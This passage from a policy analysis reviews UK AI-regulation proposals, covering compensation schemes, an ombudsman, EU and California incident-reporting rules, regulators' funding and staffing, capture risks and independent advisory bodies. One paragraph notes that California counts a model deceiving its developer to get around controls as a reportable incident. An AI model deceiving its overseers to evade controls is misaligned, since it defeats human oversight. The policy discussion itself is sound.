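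No-fault compensation removes the need to prove that anyone did wrong. Britain set up such schemes for victims of thalidomide and for patients who received infected blood, but Smakman and Davies observe that this happened only because the scandals attracted enough attention. Vaccines are an exception, as a permanent scheme pays £120,000 to people severely disabled by certain vaccines, though claimants must still show that the vaccine probably caused the disability. Claimants to a similar fund for AI would also have to show causation, which may be harder than proving negligence. The fund would also do little to deter carelessness unless the companies that caused the most harm paid the most into it.

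An ombudsman could help with smaller disputes. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints against financial businesses at no cost to the customer, and a business must comply with a final decision if the customer accepts it. Smakman and Davies propose a similar service for AI, which could also direct people to the right regulator and show the government where harm is occurring. The service would receive complaints only from people who knew AI had affected them, so it could not replace audits.

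Financial regulators can also publicly censure, fine or suspend individual senior managers who breach conduct rules. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over his supervision of a supplier during the bank's botched move to a new IT system. Smakman and Davies suggest similar rules for AI developers. The TSB case is at least as good an argument for applying them to organisations that buy AI, because the rules would stop managers there from simply blaming the supplier. Enforcement would be harder outside finance because managers in other industries do not usually need a regulator's approval to hold their jobs.

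### Incident-reporting laws in late 2026

Since August 2025, developers of models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The voluntary code of practice gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Makers of high-risk applications will have a similar duty under the rules that the Commission proposed postponing.

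California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

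Most of California's definition of a reportable incident requires actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to injury or death, whereas pilots must report near misses. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The EU code is closer to aviation practice because a serious security breach counts even if no one is hurt.

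The UK has no general duty to report AI incidents. Manufacturers of AI that counts as a medical device must report serious incidents involving it to the medicines regulator, but a company selling recruitment software has no equivalent duty.

There is little public evidence yet of how well the new laws work. The Commission's power to fine developers is a few months old, and California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. A low number in that summary could mean few incidents occurred or companies reported few of them. Researchers exposed the gaps in drug reporting by checking the reports against sources such as hospital records. The nearest equivalent for AI is the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports.

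## Regulators: legal basis, money, staff and independent advice

Approval gates and incident reports achieve little unless somebody has the authority, staff and knowledge to act on them. The last part of *Mission critical* is about the regulators who would do this.

### Law or voluntary promises

All the regimes in the briefing are based on statute, which makes a regulator legitimate, sets the limits of its job and lets it compel unwilling companies to cooperate. The Institute welcomed the safety practices the government had just published for developers of foundation models, but warned that they could not replace "hard regulation".

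Most of the evidence for this warning is in *New rules?*, where Smakman and Davies trace how British regulatory regimes came about. Banks largely regulated themselves until the Banking Act 1979, and supervision stayed light until the financial crisis of 2007–8. New regulators then imposed stricter rules on capital and reporting. The government first set itself climate targets that had no legal force and did little to cut emissions, so Parliament made them binding in the Climate Change Act 2008.

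This history is good evidence against relying on promises, but weaker evidence that a law will work. British banks had a statutory regulator, the Financial Services Authority, before the crash, and Parliament abolished it afterwards.

Britain still has no law on the safety of frontier AI. The Labour government said in 2024 that it would place binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses, and objects that developers can pass liability on to the weaker organisations that use their systems.

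Two months later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. For example, the government has no legal power to obtain a model for testing or to stop its release, and nobody has defined which risks are acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked who would decide what "safe" means. The committee says the government should decide, with advice from scientists and accountability to Parliament.

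The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know what standard to apply. The companies choose their own auditors and can leave the accord without breaking the law.

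Britain has already tried something similar. At the Bletchley Park summit, developers agreed to submit new models for testing to what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that, by May 2024, AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. MPs asked the next government, according to a notice on Wired-GOV, to publicly name any company that refused, which is about the strongest penalty a voluntary scheme allows.

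### The case for waiting

In 2023, the main argument for delaying AI regulation was that lawmakers did not yet understand AI well enough. Sunak made this argument before the summit, as did the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman in the *Financial Times*. Smakman and Davies reply that regulators often have to demand the evidence before anyone produces it, as with drug trials. This is a convincing case for powers to obtain information, but a weaker one for fixed technical limits, which can quickly become outdated. Smakman and Davies suggest designing a law that can change, such as the Climate Change Act, which originally required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. The government later raised this target to net zero without rebuilding the system.

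By late 2026, ministers were giving a different reason. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed an AI law. He also opposed a law requiring independent testing before release. Officials feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

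Reynolds has a point about Britain's bargaining power. Most of the developers are in the US and China, and Smakman and Davies found that medicines regulators in smaller markets tend to follow the American and European ones. Companies sometimes withhold products. In 2024, Meta kept a new version of its Llama model out of the EU, a much larger market than Britain, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

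Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. It already does this for foreign medicines and aircraft. The medicines regulator gives a shorter review to drugs that trusted regulators abroad have approved. An AI law could similarly accept the documents and test results that developers already prepare for the European Commission. A company that had already done that work would have little reason to stop selling in Britain. Reynolds's objection is much stronger against a requirement that doesn't exist in any other large market, such as a veto before release.

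The fear that AISI could lose access is a poor argument for the status quo. If companies can shut AISI out because Parliament passes a law they dislike, they already have considerable influence over British policy.

The government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure that agreement, Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Common rules would largely remove the risk of companies avoiding Britain, but they would need support from the US and China, whose rivalry Reynolds described as driving the AI race.

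Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government struggling to agree how far AI rules should go. In October, the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It would not require every developer to submit its models, but it would give the government a legal power to test them, which AISI lacks.

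### Money and staff

The Ada Lovelace Institute gives approximate figures for seven regulators in 2022 to indicate the resources that AI regulation would need. The last column below shows each budget divided by the number of staff.

| Regulator | Annual revenue or spending | Full-time equivalent staff | Amount per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Aviation Authority | £140m | 1,270 | £110,000 |
| Food Standards Agency | £100m | 2,945 | £34,000 |
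| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | £120m | 1,177 | £102,000 |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | £90m | 671 | £134,000 |
| Office of Rail and Road | £36m | 336 | £107,000 |
| Ofgem | £142m | 1,187 | £120,000 |
| Ofcom | £154m | 1,102 | £140,000 |

The Institute compares these budgets with the £100 million the government had committed over 18 months to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI. That is about £67 million a year, or 56% of the median budget of £120 million. Only the Office of Rail and Road had less. The Institute also points out that the taskforce's money was a one-off sum, whereas the regulators receive theirs every year.

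The Food Standards Agency's staff figure looks wrong. It implies a budget of £34,000 per employee, which would barely cover salaries, let alone offices and laboratories. The other six regulators had between £102,000 and £140,000 per employee. At £110,000 each, £100 million would pay for about 900 people. Part of the explanation may be that the budget figure leaves out what the agency charges slaughterhouses for inspections, and so understates its spending. An error in the staff figure would not affect the comparison of budgets.

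More importantly, the table omits the Financial Conduct Authority, which the briefing discusses elsewhere. The authority spends more than £600 million a year, about four times as much as Ofcom. Adding it would raise the average from £112 million to more than £170 million, but the median only to £130 million.

Other regulators' budgets are only a rough guide to how much money AI regulation needs, because they reflect the work each regulator does. The Food Standards Agency puts inspectors in slaughterhouses, and Ofcom manages the radio spectrum. A regulator of frontier developers would have only a few companies to watch, but it would need specialists whom those companies pay very well. Regulating uses of AI would take many more people, most of whom would work for existing regulators under Britain's current approach. A better estimate would start from the number of models and applications to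 check and the hours each check takes.

In 2024, MPs judged public funding for AI regulation by another measure, the UK revenues of leading AI developers, and found it inadequate, according to the Wired-GOV notice. The government had offered existing regulators a £10 million fund. Even if only the eight regulators in the briefing had shared it equally, each would have received £1.25 million, enough to employ about 11 people for a year at £110,000 each. Developers' revenues suggest how much they can spend on court cases and on hiring people whom regulators also need, though they don't measure a regulator's workload.

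AISI now has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and "long-term resourcing commitments". The government has therefore dealt with the criticism about one-off funding, although the annual amount is almost the same as the taskforce's and inflation has reduced its value. The budget is substantial for a body that mainly tests models and does research. AISI does not license companies, inspect their premises or handle complaints, all of which would cost extra.

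AISI's greater weakness is legal. It is not a regulator and depends on companies to cooperate. The Commons committee warns that this does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken its hardest hacking test. It could publish the finding but had no power to order OpenAI to restrict either model.

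The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has argued that laws need institutions behind them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to cover thousands of mills. But an Act of Parliament created those inspectors' jobs and let them enter the mills, and Britain now has AI experts but no equivalent Act.

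### Fees, capture and growth duties

A well-funded regulator can still be captured, meaning that it serves the wrong interests. Smakman and Davies examined this risk through commissioned case studies of medicines, finance and carbon emissions. The research drew on published literature, 28 interviews and a roundtable for each sector. The interviewees came from regulators, industry, universities, professional bodies and campaign groups. There were only seven to ten interviews per sector, and no count of how many people held each view, so the findings on capture are best read as informed opinion.

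All three sectors have regulators or advisers whose independence the law protects. Ministers appoint their leaders, and Parliament scrutinises them. But this protection can weaken. The Treasury recently sought a power to make, amend or revoke financial regulators' rules, then dropped the idea after scrutiny in Parliament.

The medicines regulator gets most of its money from the industry, and the government has cut its contribution. Some interviewees said that fees give companies leverage, and that pressure to approve drugs quickly may compromise safety. Low pay also leads staff to leave for the companies they regulated, which can make the relationship between regulator and industry too close.

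Financial regulators rely on levies that firms across the sector must pay. A levy should give a company less leverage than a fee for each application, because the company cannot withhold the money by applying somewhere else first. The cost would be harder to spread in AI, where few companies build the most advanced models. If the six companies in the White House accord split a budget of £120 million equally, each would pay £20 million a year. They could easily afford that, but the regulator would depend on each company for a sixth of its income.

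Taxpayers fund AISI, so it avoids this problem, but it relies on the same companies for access to their models. Several of its leaders also come from those companies, including its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who previously led OpenAI's governance team. AISI would struggle to recruit people who understand frontier models without hiring from the companies that build them. The House of Lords report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned about regulatory capture and called for stronger governance and transparency at AISI and its parent department.

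Smakman and Davies suggest dividing power between several institutions. To get its way, a drug company, for example, would have to influence the medicines regulator, its expert advisers and the body that judges value for the NHS. Finance also has many regulators, but interviewees described problems coordinating them. AI already has this problem in Britain, where the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates the regulators.

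Smakman and Davies also oppose giving safety regulators a duty to promote growth. A 2021 law requires the medicines regulator to consider the industry's needs, and financial regulators gained a secondary objective on growth and international competitiveness in 2023. Some experts told the researchers that the medicines regulator had begun to put industry before patients, especially when it fast-tracked drugs.

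"Mission critical" cites a 2021 *BMJ* article on fast-tracked drugs by Huseyin Naci and colleagues. About two-thirds of these drugs were no better than existing alternatives, and they had more safety problems and withdrawals. This is weak evidence against growth duties, because regulators fast-track drugs mainly to help patients who lack good treatments, and did so long before these duties existed. The two-thirds figure also means little without the equivalent for drugs approved by the ordinary route, many of which are no better than older ones either. The higher rate of safety problems is more useful, because it shows a drawback of deciding quickly.

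The case for growth duties is that regulators tend to be too cautious, because the public blames them when an approved product causes harm but rarely notices the benefits lost when they delay a good one. With AI, those lost benefits could be large. The Commons committee cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth, and up to £38 billion a year to output. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker said that the government was afraid of impeding growth and that it cited Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker and the Commons committee both disagree that regulation and growth are opposed. The committee thinks people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it.

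Financial regulation offers a compromise by ranking protection above growth, but regulators must still decide how much weight to give growth in each case. The argument for a growth duty is premature for frontier AI, because Britain has no regulator that could hold back a model by being too cautious.

### Independent advice

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested an independent body to look out for risks and opportunities, so that the government would rely less on industry expertise. Its model was the Climate Change Committee, which was created by the Climate Change Act and consists mainly of senior academics. The committee recommends a limit on national emissions for each five-year period, Parliament sets the limit, and the committee reports every year on whether the government is on course. Ministers face no formal penalty for missing a target, but campaigners have taken them to court over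 inadequate plans and sometimes forced revisions.

Schmidt and Suleyman had proposed a different model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the United Nations. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that governments approve the panel's summaries line by line, which makes the summaries cautious. A government also cannot easily dispute a summary it has approved, a benefit the briefing overlooks. But the IPCC does a different job from the Climate Change Committee, which checks whether one government is keeping its commitments.

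An AI version of the committee would be harder to run. Climate advisers can measure emissions against a legal target, but Parliament has set no equivalent for AI. The Institute acknowledges that both climate bodies also depend on a scientific consensus about the danger, which does not exist for AI. Political agreement has weakened even on climate, and the Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act.

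Three newer bodies do parts of the job. AISI can test unreleased models, which gives it evidence that outside academics lack, but it sits within government and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, draws on about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments can comment on drafts, but the writers control the text, so the report avoids the Institute's main objection to the IPCC. The report makes no policy recommendations. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

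None of the three has the job of telling Parliament each year whether the British government has kept its promises. Select committees do some of this work, but they cover many other subjects and depend heavily on witnesses for technical knowledge.

The Institute warned in 2023 that research must not replace regulation. It argued that governments had treated climate change as a research question for decades, despite the evidence, and could make the same mistake with AI. Since then, Britain has built one of the world's leading centres for testing AI but has passed no law on frontier models. More research is unlikely to end the delay, because ministers no longer say they know too little to legislate. Their main worry is that AI companies would take their models elsewhere.
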